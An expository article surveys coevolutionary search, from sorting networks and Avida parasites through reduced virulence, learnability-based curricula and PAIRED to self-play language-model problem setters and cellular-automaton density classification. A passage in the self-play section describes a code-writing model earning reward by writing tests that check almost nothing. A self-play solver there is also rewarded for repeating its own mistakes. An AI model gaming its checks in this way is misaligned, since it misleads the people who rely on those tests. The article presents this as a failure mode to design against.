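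Both versions had the 32 supplied comparisons, so these do not explain the difference. But they do make the result weaker evidence of evolution's power, because evolution was completing the second half of a design whose first half people had worked out. This made the search much smaller. There are 120 ways to choose two lines out of 16, so 60 free positions allow about $10^{125}$ networks, while 28 free positions allow about $10^{58}$.

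### Later experiments with the same problem

Cartlidge reran a version of the experiment with proper controls, using 13 inputs and networks of 45 comparisons. The networks started at random, with no opening comparisons supplied, and reproduced asexually. Each parasite carried 40 lists. In the control condition, the lists were generated at random rather than inherited, which amounts to ordinary evolution. Cartlidge did 30 runs for each combination of condition and population size, and tested the best networks on every possible list of zeros and ones. This test was not used for selection.

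When opponents came from anywhere in the population, parasites rewarded in the standard way did not clearly beat random lists until there were 100 networks. In smaller populations, the parasites often defeated every network and the two sides disengaged. Parasites with a weaker incentive to win, called reduced virulence and discussed in the next section, did significantly better than random lists. The result shows that adding parasites can be no better than drawing tests at random, but it does not refute Hillis's finding, because his population had about 290 times as many networks as Cartlidge's largest, which had 225.

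Finding a hard test is much easier than finding a good network. Olsson, in *A Host-Parasite Genetic Algorithm for Asymmetric Tasks*, measured the difference with an algorithm that evolved one side at a time. The networks evolved until one of them solved every test in the current population and in an archive of earlier winners. Then the tests evolved until one exposed a flaw in that network, and the cycle began again. With six inputs, finding such a test took fewer than 4 generations on average, while finding a network that could pass it took 218. With seven inputs, the averages were 10 and 535. Evolving the networks took 97 to 98 per cent of all generations.

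This way, the algorithm found perfect networks after evaluating less than two thirds as many individuals as a version that evolved both sides together, but it ran more tests. When both sides evolve together, running one network on one list gives information about both, whereas Olsson's scheme uses the result only to evaluate the side that is evolving. Whether evolving the tests saves computation depends partly on whether one counts individuals evaluated or tests run.

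### The record today

Nobody has beaten Green's 60 comparisons for 16 inputs. Dobbelaere's table in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* gives a proven lower bound of 57, so a network with 57, 58 or 59 comparisons remains possible. The exact minimum is known only up to 12 inputs, where it is 39, according to *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The entry also records a conjecture that 60 is the minimum for 16 inputs.

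Later evolutionary searches closed the one-comparison gap that Hillis left. Sergeev cites three computer searches, from 1995, 2002 and 2013, that produced 60-comparison networks with a different structure from Green's. These networks contain a much reduced version of the opening that Hillis supplied, so a search can reach 60 without the full 32 comparisons. The two more recent searches used the mathematics of the problem, one by treating networks that differ only in the labelling of their lines as the same network, and the other by using symmetry. Dobbelaere's search program also found a 60-comparison network, whose last three layers are identical to Green's.

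*Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) reduced the number of layers needed for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 to 13. Comparisons in the same layer can run at the same time, so fewer layers make a faster circuit. The search considered only symmetric networks. It extended their openings one comparison at a time, keeping those that left the fewest different patterns of zeros and ones, and a program for solving logical constraints then tried to complete them. In October 2026, an AI agent described by Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026) in *Infinity Machine* itself chose the 31-input problem and wrote its own checking program. It matched the record of 180 comparisons but did not beat it, and the model usage cost \$7.59.

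### Parasites and complexity in digital organisms

Hillis's experiment had no control in which the opponents were difficult but did not respond. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) included one in a different system, Avida, a computer world populated by small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Host programs must perform at least one of nine logic functions to get the resources they need to reproduce. All nine can be built from NAND, a single basic operation, so the study measures a function's complexity by the smallest number of NANDs it requires, from one to five. The hardest function, EQU, checks whether two inputs are equal. The shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

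A parasite in Avida can infect a host if the two perform at least one function in common, and it then takes 80 per cent of the host's processing time. Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Every population started with a host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions, and hosts earned no more for difficult functions than for easy ones. The function EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. When the experimenters removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any.

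An ordinary arms race cannot explain this, because a complex function gives no general protection against parasites that perform simple ones. Only whether host and parasite match matters. The hosts could have switched back and forth between two easy functions forever. Zaman and colleagues argue that the parasites prevented this by retaining a "memory" of earlier hosts. Most hosts performed only one function, but individual parasites often evolved to perform four or five, including ones that had become rare among the hosts. A host that returned to an old function would still meet parasites able to exploit it. The safest escape was a function that no host had used before, which had to be a harder one once the easy ones had run out. The parasite population thus served the same purpose as an archive of past opponents in machine learning, without a programmer having to build one.

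To test this account, Zaman and colleagues removed the populations. They picked a single mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a single mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. Both sides kept adapting, but without a varied population, broad parasites no longer had an advantage. The hosts became no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites.

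Two further treatments kept the variety but stopped the parasites from responding to the hosts. In one, hosts faced a fixed mixture of parasites saved from the middle of an earlier run. In the other, the mixture changed exactly as it had in the earlier run, whatever the new hosts did. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites, but much less complex hosts than true co-evolution. The fixed mixture is the more informative comparison because its parasites died out in only 3 of 49 runs. The replayed parasites died out in 30 runs, which left many hosts with nothing to escape from.

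This supports Hillis's idea that parasites help by responding to whatever is common, and so does the hosts' ancestry. In populations that kept their parasites, the surviving hosts' most recent common ancestor typically lived 3 per cent of the way into the run, compared with 70 per cent in populations without parasites. Separate lineages had therefore coexisted almost from the beginning when parasites were present. Zaman and colleagues also found that mutations that switch a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Since Avida's organisms mixed freely and reproduced without sex, the effect did not depend on a grid or recombination. The study has no bearing on whether parasites save computation, because Avida's parasites did not replace a longer list of tests.

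In an earlier Avida study without parasites, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when the experimenters rewarded harder functions more, which made each simpler function a beneficial step towards the next. Populations with parasites evolved EQU somewhat less often, but the experimenters did not have to decide in advance how much to reward each function.

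## Opponents that are too hard: from parasite virulence to problems written by AI

When parasites defeat every host, the two sides disengage. The algorithm then picks parents at random, so harmful mutations spread as easily as useful ones. The usual scoring makes disengagement more likely because it gives more offspring to a parasite that beats all ten hosts than to one that beats nine, even though only the latter shows which host is best.

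### Parasites that hold back

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, based their remedy on the fact that many natural parasites do not kill. A cold spreads when its host goes out and meets people, so a strain that put every victim in bed would spread less. Malaria, which mosquitoes carry from host to host, can be far more dangerous. Cartlidge gives the example of myxomatosis, a viral disease introduced to Australia in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but by 1957 the rabbits were more resistant and the virus was milder. Moderately deadly strains spread best, because the deadliest left mosquitoes little time to pick them up and the mildest produced few open sores for mosquitoes to feed on.

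Instead of rewarding a parasite for every host it defeated, Cartlidge and Bullock gave it the most fitness when its hosts won a quarter of their contests. Their paper shows this rule only as a curve, but Cartlidge's later thesis has a general formula, in which $v$ is the virulence:

$$f(x,v)=\frac{2x}{v}-\frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

Here $x$ is the parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in the same generation, and $v$ is between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals $1-(1-x/v)^2$, so fitness peaks at 1 when $x=v$.

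| Relative score $x$ | $v=1$ | $v=0.75$ | $v=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At $v=1$, the formula ranks parasites in the same order as their raw scores. Cartlidge let the best of a few randomly drawn individuals reproduce, so only the ranking mattered and $v=1$ was equivalent to ordinary co-evolution. At $v=0.5$, the parasite that wins most often gets no more fitness than one that never wins.

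Because $x$ is relative to the best parasite's score, $v=0.75$ gives the highest fitness to a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one. If the best parasite wins 60 per cent of its contests, the fittest is one that wins 45 per cent. If every parasite beats every host, then $x=1$ for all of them and they all have the same fitness whatever the value of $v$, so the formula can prevent disengagement but can't end it once it has happened.

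### Counting ones and sorting numbers

Cartlidge tested this with a game in which each individual is a string of 100 bits and the string with more ones wins. The 25 hosts and 25 parasites started with all zeros, and each played five opponents per generation. Parasites had an advantage because 90 per cent of their mutations produced a one, compared with half of the hosts' mutations.

With ordinary scoring, the parasites pulled so far ahead within 50 generations that the two sides never competed meaningfully again. Both then drifted towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 50 ones for hosts and 90 for parasites. With $v=0.75$ from the start, the populations stayed engaged for all 600 generations and both reached higher levels. Lowering the virulence after the populations had separated made no difference. In 30 further runs per setting, lowering it also had no effect on how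 long separated populations took to meet again by chance.

Hosts that faced random strings instead of evolving parasites averaged about 60 ones. Hosts facing evolving parasites averaged about 90 when engaged, but only about 50 when disengaged. Evolving the parasites was therefore worse than drawing strings at random whenever the two populations were disengaged for long enough.

Holding parasites back also makes the solutions worse. Cartlidge guaranteed engagement by making a single population play against itself, and after 600 generations the average number of ones was 99.1 at $v=1$, 94.8 at $v=0.75$ and 75.1 at $v=0.5$. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because in a single population the solutions also lose fitness for winning too often, while in the version with hosts and parasites only the parasites do. Even there, low virulence tended to leave both sides engaged but short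 of the best solution, so Cartlidge advises setting $v$ as high as possible without losing engagement.

In Cartlidge and Bullock's runs with 13-input sorting networks, moderate virulence helped more in populations of 25 networks than in populations of 50 or 100. This fits the idea that moderate virulence works by preventing disengagement, which is more common in small populations. In the thesis, when contests were held on a grid, parasites with $v=0.75$ or $v=0.5$ beat both ordinary parasites and random lists at every population size. Parasites on a grid meet the same family of networks over many generations, so they can specialise in its faults, which gives them a further advantage.

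The best value of $v$ probably changes during a run, because the side with the advantage can change. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a method that learns to adjust $v$ as engagement varies. It outperformed the earlier reduced-virulence method on sorting networks and on finding routes through mazes.

### The same curve without parasites

At $v=0.5$ the formula becomes $4x(1-x)$. Two decades later, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, began to choose training tasks by a score of the same shape, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives this score from two simple models of learning. It was inspired by the zone of proximal development, an idea from educational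 psychology that learners progress fastest on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score and calls it learnability. It credits Tzannetos and colleagues and does not cite the work on virulence. The derivation starts from a model of learning rather than from parasites, so the two fields appear to have reached the rule independently.

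Rutherford and colleagues explain the score as a product. The first factor, $p$, is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second, $1-p$, is how much room it has to improve. A standard model of skill gives the same answer. Suppose an agent with skill $s$ succeeds with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Then:

$$\frac{dp}{ds}=p(1-p)$$

A small gain in skill therefore raises the success rate about 25 times as much when $p$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.01.

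The score is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. This variance is across a population for a parasite that beats half its hosts, and across repeated attempts for a single agent. Apart from the factor of 4, the two formulas match exactly only if the best parasite wins every contest, because otherwise $x$ is not the plain win rate. The populations are also closest to disengaging when the best parasite wins every contest.

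### Mazes with no way out

A test designer that learns can have the same problem without evolution. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that could see only nearby squares to find a goal in a maze. A second network, the adversary, built each maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one by one. If its reward is the negative of the agent's, the adversary does best by walling off the goal. The agent then scores zero however skilled it is, and learns nothing. Agents trained this way did not learn to solve more complex mazes than agents trained on random mazes did.

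Dennis and colleagues' solution, PAIRED, adds a second learner. The original agent is the protagonist, the new one is the antagonist, and both attempt the same maze. If $U$ is the reward a learner earns, the adversary receives the difference, which serves as an estimate of regret:

$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist})$$

The adversary now gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners score zero, or for a maze that both solve equally well. It has to find a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions score higher, the easiest such maze gives the adversary the most reward, because the antagonist finishes it soonest. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

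In two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 and 18 per cent of attempts. Agents trained with the ordinary adversary succeeded in 10 and 0 per cent, and those trained on random mazes never succeeded. PAIRED also did better than the ordinary adversary in training a simulated one-legged robot whose joints the adversary could push. The ordinary adversary was useful only while the experimenters limited its strength. When they removed the limit, it drove the robot's reward to zero.

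A similar idea already existed in co-evolution. Cartlidge describes the "friendly competitor" method that Ficici and Pollack proposed in 1998, in which parasites gain fitness by being easy for one population of hosts and hard for another. Dennis and colleagues cite neither that method nor reduced virulence. They took regret from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed choosing the action whose worst-case regret is smallest. They proved that the protagonist does this if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best reply, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

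True regret compares the agent with the best possible player, while PAIRED has only another learner. If both fail at a maze that a better agent could solve, the estimate is zero and the adversary has no reason to build it. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best result over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. This makes the estimate positive even for two equally good learners. Suppose each solves a maze with probability $p$, a solution is worth 1, and the antagonist gets two attempts. At least one of the two succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, so the expected estimate is:

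$$1-(1-p)^2-p=p(1-p)$$

This is the learnability score again. With five attempts, the estimate peaks at mazes that the learners solve about a third of the time.

### What regret estimates select

Most later methods generate training levels at random instead of using an adversary, estimate the agent's regret on each level, and train on the levels with the highest estimates. Some also mutate those levels to make new ones. The methods estimate regret from the agent's own records, for example as the gap between the best reward it has earned on a level and the reward it predicts.

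Rutherford and colleagues tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. One did not correlate with learnability, and the other correlated only weakly. The agent had already mastered most of the levels these methods stored for training. Its average success rate on them was between 84 and 97 per cent, and their average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25.

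The alternative from Rutherford and colleagues measures success directly. In the robot tasks, they ran the agent on 5,000 random levels, kept the 100 with the highest $p(1-p)$, trained it on those for 50 updates, and then repeated the process with new levels. To test each agent, they ran it on 10,000 solvable levels, then ran it again on the ones where it had done worst. Agents trained on learnable levels did better on this test than agents trained with the regret estimates in all four settings they tried. The differences were much smaller on typical levels, most of which agents trained by any of the methods could solve.

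These results are evidence against the estimates of regret rather than against regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues also scored levels by their failure rate, $1-p$, after removing every impossible level. This score is close to true regret, and it did as well as learnability on the single-robot task. Without the filter it did poorly, because it favoured impossible levels. Rewarding failure can therefore work if something else ensures that success is possible, but a designer often cannot check that it is.

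### An attacker with a budget

Another way to prevent impossible tests is to make harder tests use more of a limited resource. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained four defenders against an attacker that designs enemy units by choosing each one's health, speed, damage and other traits. The attacker is rewarded for winning quickly, with no regret term to restrain it, but it has limited energy, and the energy a unit requires rises steeply with its strength. The defenders also receive small rewards for each step they survive and each unit they destroy, so they can learn even from games they lose.

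After 500 games, the attacker sent in units on both flanks in 94 per cent of games, and sent one unit in directly behind another in 98 per cent. An attacker trained against defenders that moved at random used these tactics in only 14 and 21 per cent of games, respectively. Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produced the tactics. However, games against random defenders lasted 14 steps on average, compared with 83 in the main experiment, so there was much less time for any tactic to appear. The attacker in the main experiment used the tactics about 25 times as often per game but only about four times as often per step, so some real difference seems to remain.

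The study doesn't show that the defenders became better in general. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps, but they faced a weaker opponent, and Hill tested neither group against a held-out attacker. Hill also cites rising and falling survival times as a sign of Red Queen dynamics, but the published curve is an illustration rather than data from a single run.

### Language models that set their own problems

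A language model can write problems as well as solve them, which could remove the need for human-written questions. Developers often train the solver by letting it attempt each problem several times and comparing each attempt's reward with the average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the solver learns nothing. With eight attempts, the chance of this is about 66 per cent if the model solves the problem 5 per cent of the time, and less than 1 per cent if it solves it 50 per cent of the time.

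In Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a single model both sets and solves the problems. It writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. If it succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, its reward for setting the problem is $1-p$, or zero if $p$ is 0.

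R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published a few months later, trains two copies of a model, one to set mathematics problems and the other to solve them. Nothing checks the answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct and $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with it. The setter's reward is $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, apart from a penalty for repetition. The table compares these rules with a plain reward for failure and with the virulence formula at $v=0.5$, assuming that the best parasite wins every contest:

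| Solver's success rate $p$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward for failure | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Virulence formula, $v=0.5$ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Absolute Zero uses the plain reward, except that problems the model never solves get zero. This removes the incentive to set impossible problems. The reward is still highest for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, whereas R-Zero's is highest for problems of medium difficulty.

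Both methods improved small models. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average across coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by about 6.5 points. Without training the setter, Absolute Zero scored only 1.4 points lower in a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, while R-Zero scored about 4 points lower. Most of Absolute Zero's gain therefore came from practising on problems with checkable answers, rather than from an arms race between setter and solver.

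Training can also degrade over successive rounds. In R-Zero, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. As problems get harder, the most common answer is more often wrong, and the solver is then rewarded for repeating the mistake. The setter's reward makes this worse, because a badly worded question that splits the answers evenly earns as much reward as a good one. Problems can also become less varied, because once one type earns high rewards, training does little to push the setter towards others. R-Zero's penalty for questions with similar wording catches near-copies, but not the same idea in new words.

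One response is to bring in material from outside. SPICE, which Liu and colleagues published in late 2025, gives the setter a document that the solver can't see, so that the answer comes from the text and the topics vary with the documents. The setter's reward is highest when the solver is right half the time, where the variance of its results, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, from January 2026, Sundaram and colleagues used real mathematics problems, rewarding the setter for how much the solver improved on ones it had failed in all 128 attempts. This avoided the instability and narrowing they saw with rewards based only on the solver's behaviour. They also found that a clear, well-formed question mattered more than a correct answer, so wrong labels may do less damage than the figures for R-Zero suggest.

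Collusion is especially easy for models that write both code and tests. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes the tests, the easiest way to earn it is to write tests that check almost nothing. CURE (Wang et al., 2025) avoids this by using trusted tests to sort the model's programs into correct and faulty ones. A new test earns reward if the correct programs pass it and the faulty ones fail. An impossible test loses reward because correct programs fail it too. Self-play SWE-RL, from Meta in December 2025, is more competitive. One model inserts bugs into real software and then tries to repair them, and it earns the most for bugs that it repairs only rarely. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

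### Virulence or variance

The statistical account, that a learning signal needs variance, explains more of these results than the biological one. It applies to Rutherford and colleagues' method, which has no population of tests, no inheritance and no opponent. It also fits the virulence formula better than the biological comparison with colds and rabbits. In nature, selection sets a parasite's virulence through its effect on transmission, but in the algorithm a programmer chooses $v$. Cartlidge also considered rewarding parasites directly for the spread in their hosts' scores, and expected this to behave much like reduced virulence in many cases. He preferred the formula because it usually takes less computation and has an adjustable setting.

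But variance in an agent's success doesn't make a task useful for learning if the variance comes from chance. An agent guessing a coin toss succeeds half the time, which gives the task the highest possible learnability score even though practice can't improve the guesses. Rutherford and colleagues limited their method to tasks with deterministic outcomes, and R-Zero's ambiguous questions show what can go wrong without such a limit.

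Variance on each test can also disappear when the results are added up, as another of Cartlidge's experiments shows. Each parasite's genes set the bias of a coin toss, and the result decided which of two kinds of gene a host had to match. With ordinary virulence, the hosts alternated between specialising in heads and in tails. Cartlidge then made hosts that beat the same parasite share the reward, a common way to encourage variety. Half the hosts came to specialise in heads and half in tails. Each toss now split the population evenly, the most variance possible on a pass-or-fail test, but every host won about half its contests overall and progress stopped. With $v=0.5$ and no sharing, the hosts became generalists that could match some parasites whichever way the coin landed.

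## Cellular automata on a grid: what local interaction adds

In Cartlidge's coin-toss game, hosts could do well for a while by specialising in heads. Density classification, the task of finding the majority in a row of zeros and ones, has a similar trap. Around 2000, several researchers used this task to study when co-evolution succeeds. Some put the hosts and parasites on a grid and shuffled them to see what changed when neighbours no longer stayed together.

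### The density classification task

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, that all change at the same time according to one rule. The usual version of the task has 149 cells joined in a ring. A cell's next value depends on its own value and on the three cells to either side. Those seven cells can form $2^7=128$ patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 digits, one for each pattern. Within 320 steps, the rule has to turn every cell into whichever value most cells had at the start. There are no ties, because 149 is odd.

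Each cell responds to less than 5 per cent of the row, so information about the majority has to travel from cell to cell, whereas a program that could read the whole row would only have to count. The task suits the study of co-evolution because the starting strings can naturally serve as the parasites. There are $2^{149}$ strings, far too many to test them all. Their difficulty depends largely on density, the share of 1s, and is greatest when the density is near one half.

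Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, describe three types of strategy. A default rule gives every string the same answer and is right half the time. A block-expanding rule might answer 0 unless the string contains a long run of 1s, usually seven or more, which then grows until it fills the row. Such rules are right 55 to 72 per cent of the time, because long runs of 1s are more common in strings with many 1s. The best rules use a particle strategy, in which regions with different patterns form along the row and interact, combining information from distant cells. They are right at least 72 per cent of the time. These figures come from strings in which each digit is chosen by a coin toss. About 95 per cent of such strings have between 63 and 86 ones, so most are hard to classify.

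Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single rule can correctly classify every string of every length. Their proof gave no upper limit on accuracy, and the best rule known when Pagie and Mitchell wrote was right 86 per cent of the time. Yet *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* shows that two very simple rules, applied one after the other, are always right, so the task is hard only because a single rule has to do the work of both. The first rule moves each 1 a step to the right if the next cell is 0, until no two copies of the minority digit are adjacent. The second gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two nearest neighbours, so runs of the majority digit grow until they fill the row.

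### How the populations cycle

Paredis (1997), in *Coevolving Cellular Automata*, evolved rules and strings against each other as prey and predators. The paper's subtitle is "Be Aware of the Red Queen!", and the cycle behind that warning has three steps:

1. Suppose most strings currently have more 0s than 1s. A rule that always answers 0 gets them right. A good classifier that makes occasional mistakes does worse, and one that makes none does no better.
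2. Rules that always answer 0 take over. Any string with more 1s than 0s now defeats the whole population, so such strings multiply.
3. Rules that always answer 1 get the new strings right and take over in turn, and strings with more 0s return.

Paredis avoided the cycle by replacing the evolving strings with random ones, which meant giving up co-evolution.

Pagie and Hogeweg (2001), in *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization*, kept the evolving strings but put both populations on a grid. They also changed the parasites' reward so that a string that defeated its rule earned more the further its density was from one half. The hardest strings therefore earned least, much as reduced virulence holds back the strongest parasites. Good classifiers evolved on the grid. But when Pagie and Hogeweg mixed the populations globally, so that no spatial patterns could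 form, the cycle returned despite the changed reward, and the rules gave every string the same answer.

The grid can make such a difference because contests on it are local, so one region can be at the first step of the cycle while another is at the second. Where the regions meet, a rule may be tested on five strings with mostly 0s and four with mostly 1s. Always answering 0 then gets five right and always answering 1 gets four, so a rule that can tell some of the strings apart beats both.

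The grid also slows the spread of a successful rule. On Pagie and Mitchell's grid of 30 by 30 points, with joined edges, the best of nine neighbouring rules took the central point half the time. A new rule could advance only one point per generation, so it needed at least 15 generations to reach the furthest point. If a program shuffled the same population after every generation, a rule that outscored all others would make up about 99 per cent of it after six generations. On the grid, the strings inside a growing patch have time to evolve against the new rule before it spreads across the whole grid. Pagie and Mitchell started their runs with strings made up entirely of 0s, which sets off the cycle, but on the grid the cycle did not last.

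In biology too, mixing affects whether hosts evolve to resist, and parasites to infect, a broad range of types, as Ashby, Gupta and Buckling (2014) note in *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution*.

### What the evolving strings contribute

Pagie and Mitchell kept the grid but changed how the strings were produced, evolving them alongside the rules. Each point held one rule and one string. A rule's fitness depended on the nine strings at and around its point, while a string's fitness depended only on the rule at the same point. Both populations used mutation without recombination. A particle strategy evolved in 86 of 100 runs of 5,000 generations each. One evolved in only 2 of 100 control runs, which used new random strings in every generation, with every density equally likely.

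The comparison between 86 and 2 is often useful as evidence for co-evolution, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a grid, because both versions had one. It does show that a grid with ordinary random tests is rarely enough for this problem.

In a third version, only the density of each string evolved, and the program arranged the digits at random. This produced particle strategies in 23 runs. Evolving densities can keep the tests suitably difficult, because the densities start at easy values and move towards one half as the rules improve. Raising the number of successful runs from 23 to 86 required evolving the arrangement of the digits as well. Pagie and Mitchell found that strings evolved "deceptive blocks", such as a long block of 1s in a string that has few 1s overall. A block-expanding rule expands this block and gives the wrong answer. In the run they examined, deceptive blocks were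 much more common than expected by chance while block-expanding rules were the best in the population. This pressure favoured rules that did not depend on long blocks.

The same pressure seems to have made the winning rules less general. The best particle rules averaged 76 per cent accuracy on random strings when the whole string evolved, but 80 per cent when only its density evolved. Some of the gap may come from which runs succeeded, because the first average covers 86 runs and the second only 23. If evolving the whole string helped weaker runs barely reach a particle strategy, those runs would lower the first average.

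The run that Pagie and Mitchell examined closely gives more direct evidence of specialisation. They tested five particle rules from its last generation on strings from earlier generations, then on random strings with the same densities. The rules did better on strings from the block-expanding period than on the matching random strings, so they were using the old deceptive blocks as clues to the right answer. But they did worse on strings that had evolved against particle rules than on random ones. The rules had adapted to patterns that their opponents produced and that ordinary strings rarely contain.

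### Shuffling the neighbours

The cleanest test of the grid comes from a different problem. In *The role of Speciation in Spatial Coevolutionary Function Approximation*, de Boer (2007) evolved formulas to match a target function:

$$\frac{1}{1+x^{-4}}+\frac{1}{1+y^{-4}}$$

The hosts were formulas built from $x$, $y$, constants and the four arithmetic operations. Each parasite was a pair of values for $x$ and $y$, and it did well when nearby formulas gave the wrong result for those values. A grid of 50 by 50 points held 2,500 hosts and 2,500 parasites.

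In one version, hosts and parasites stayed where they were, and their offspring appeared next to them. In the other, the program moved every host and parasite to a random point after each generation. In both versions, each host faced nine parasites and competed with eight other hosts. The function was found in 27 of 30 runs with stable neighbourhoods, but in only 3 of 30 with shuffling. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and it must come from neighbours staying together over time rather than from the small size of the contests.

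De Boer then traced how this happened. Within 25 generations, the parasites split into groups that specialised in different parts of the function. In the undisturbed version, these groups moved across the grid in waves. The hosts also split into groups, each adapted to one group of parasites, and several host lineages from the start of the run survived until one formula solved the whole problem. In the shuffled version, the groups of parasites grew and shrank abruptly. All the hosts in a generation typically descended from a single host 50 generations earlier, so whatever the other lineages had evolved was lost. These patterns were clear in five of the six undisturbed runs and four of the six shuffled runs that de Boer examined.

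The parasites were about 15 per cent more diverse in the shuffled version, so the grid did not help by exposing hosts to more varied tests. On the grid, more than half of the points kept the same parasite from one generation to the next. A host lineage therefore faced a similar problem for long enough to adapt to it, then faced a different one when groups met. De Boer left open whether the winning lineages live on the borders between groups or inside them, so the explanation that groups meeting helped is plausible but has not been observed.

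### Local tests

Shuffling breaks up several things at once, including the pairing between a host and the parasites that have evolved against its ancestors. Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, a thesis that Mitchell supervised, changed the tests instead. Williams used the same target function and grid size, kept competition between hosts local, and did 50 runs with each of five ways to score a host:

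| Basis of a host's score | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nine neighbouring parasites | 78% |
| All 2,500 parasites | 52% |
| Nine random points of the function | 14% |
| All 676 points, with shared credit | 12% |
| All 676 points, equally weighted | 0% |

In Williams's experiments, evolving parasites did far better than the same number of random points. An earlier study by Pagie and Hogeweg had found a much smaller gap, but it used only 20 runs for each method. Co-evolution succeeded in 45 per cent of those runs and random points in 35 per cent. Williams traced the improvement in co-evolution over the earlier study to starting the parasites at random points instead of all at one point, but could not explain why random points did worse than before.

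The first two rows give evidence about the grid's effect. When a host's score depended on the whole parasite population, the parasites kept returning to points they had left, a sign that hosts were forgetting how to solve them. Williams attributes the lower success rate to the loss of local targeting. However, this version also raised the tests per host from 9 to 2,500, and a small set of tests may itself help by letting hosts improve on part of the problem first. Testing each host against nine parasites drawn from anywhere on the grid would have separated the two explanations.

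Local testing accounts for a difference of at most 26 percentage points, whereas shuffling made a difference of 80 points in de Boer's experiment. The two programs differed in other ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that letting lineages stay in place matters more than testing them only on local parasites.

### Sharing the credit

A grid is one way to keep several types alive. EvCA's *Coevolution in Evolutionary Optimization*, a page from 2000 by the research group that ran several of these studies, lists sharing as another. In resource sharing, each test is worth a fixed amount, split equally among the hosts that solve it. If 100 rules classify a string correctly, each earns 1/100 for it, while a rule that is one of only two to classify a string correctly earns 1/2, as much as it would earn from 50 of the common strings. A rule with an unusual ability can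 therefore survive even if it gets fewer strings right overall.

Juillé and Pollack had combined resource sharing with co-evolution to evolve the density classification rule with 86 per cent accuracy, and they credited co-evolution. Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000), in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, tested that explanation by adding one technique at a time. They used 200 rules and 200 strings, with no grid, and did 50 runs of 1,000 generations for each method. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one rule reached each level of accuracy:

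| Method | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 29% | 6% |
| Resource sharing only | 43% | 10% |
| Resource sharing and co-evolution | 47% | 27% |

Werfel and colleagues did not rerun co-evolution alone, because Paredis's work and their own earlier tests had shown that it never reached 70 per cent. They concluded that resource sharing was the key technique and that co-evolution helped only when combined with it.

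The table supports a weaker conclusion. At 70 per cent accuracy, co-evolution added almost nothing to resource sharing, but at 80 per cent it added more than sharing had. With about 50 runs per method, the rise from 29 to 43 per cent could well be chance, and the rise from 10 to 27 per cent is only somewhat harder to attribute to chance. The case for resource sharing therefore depends mostly on the failure of co-evolution without it, but Pagie and Mitchell's 86 successful runs used a grid and no resource sharing.

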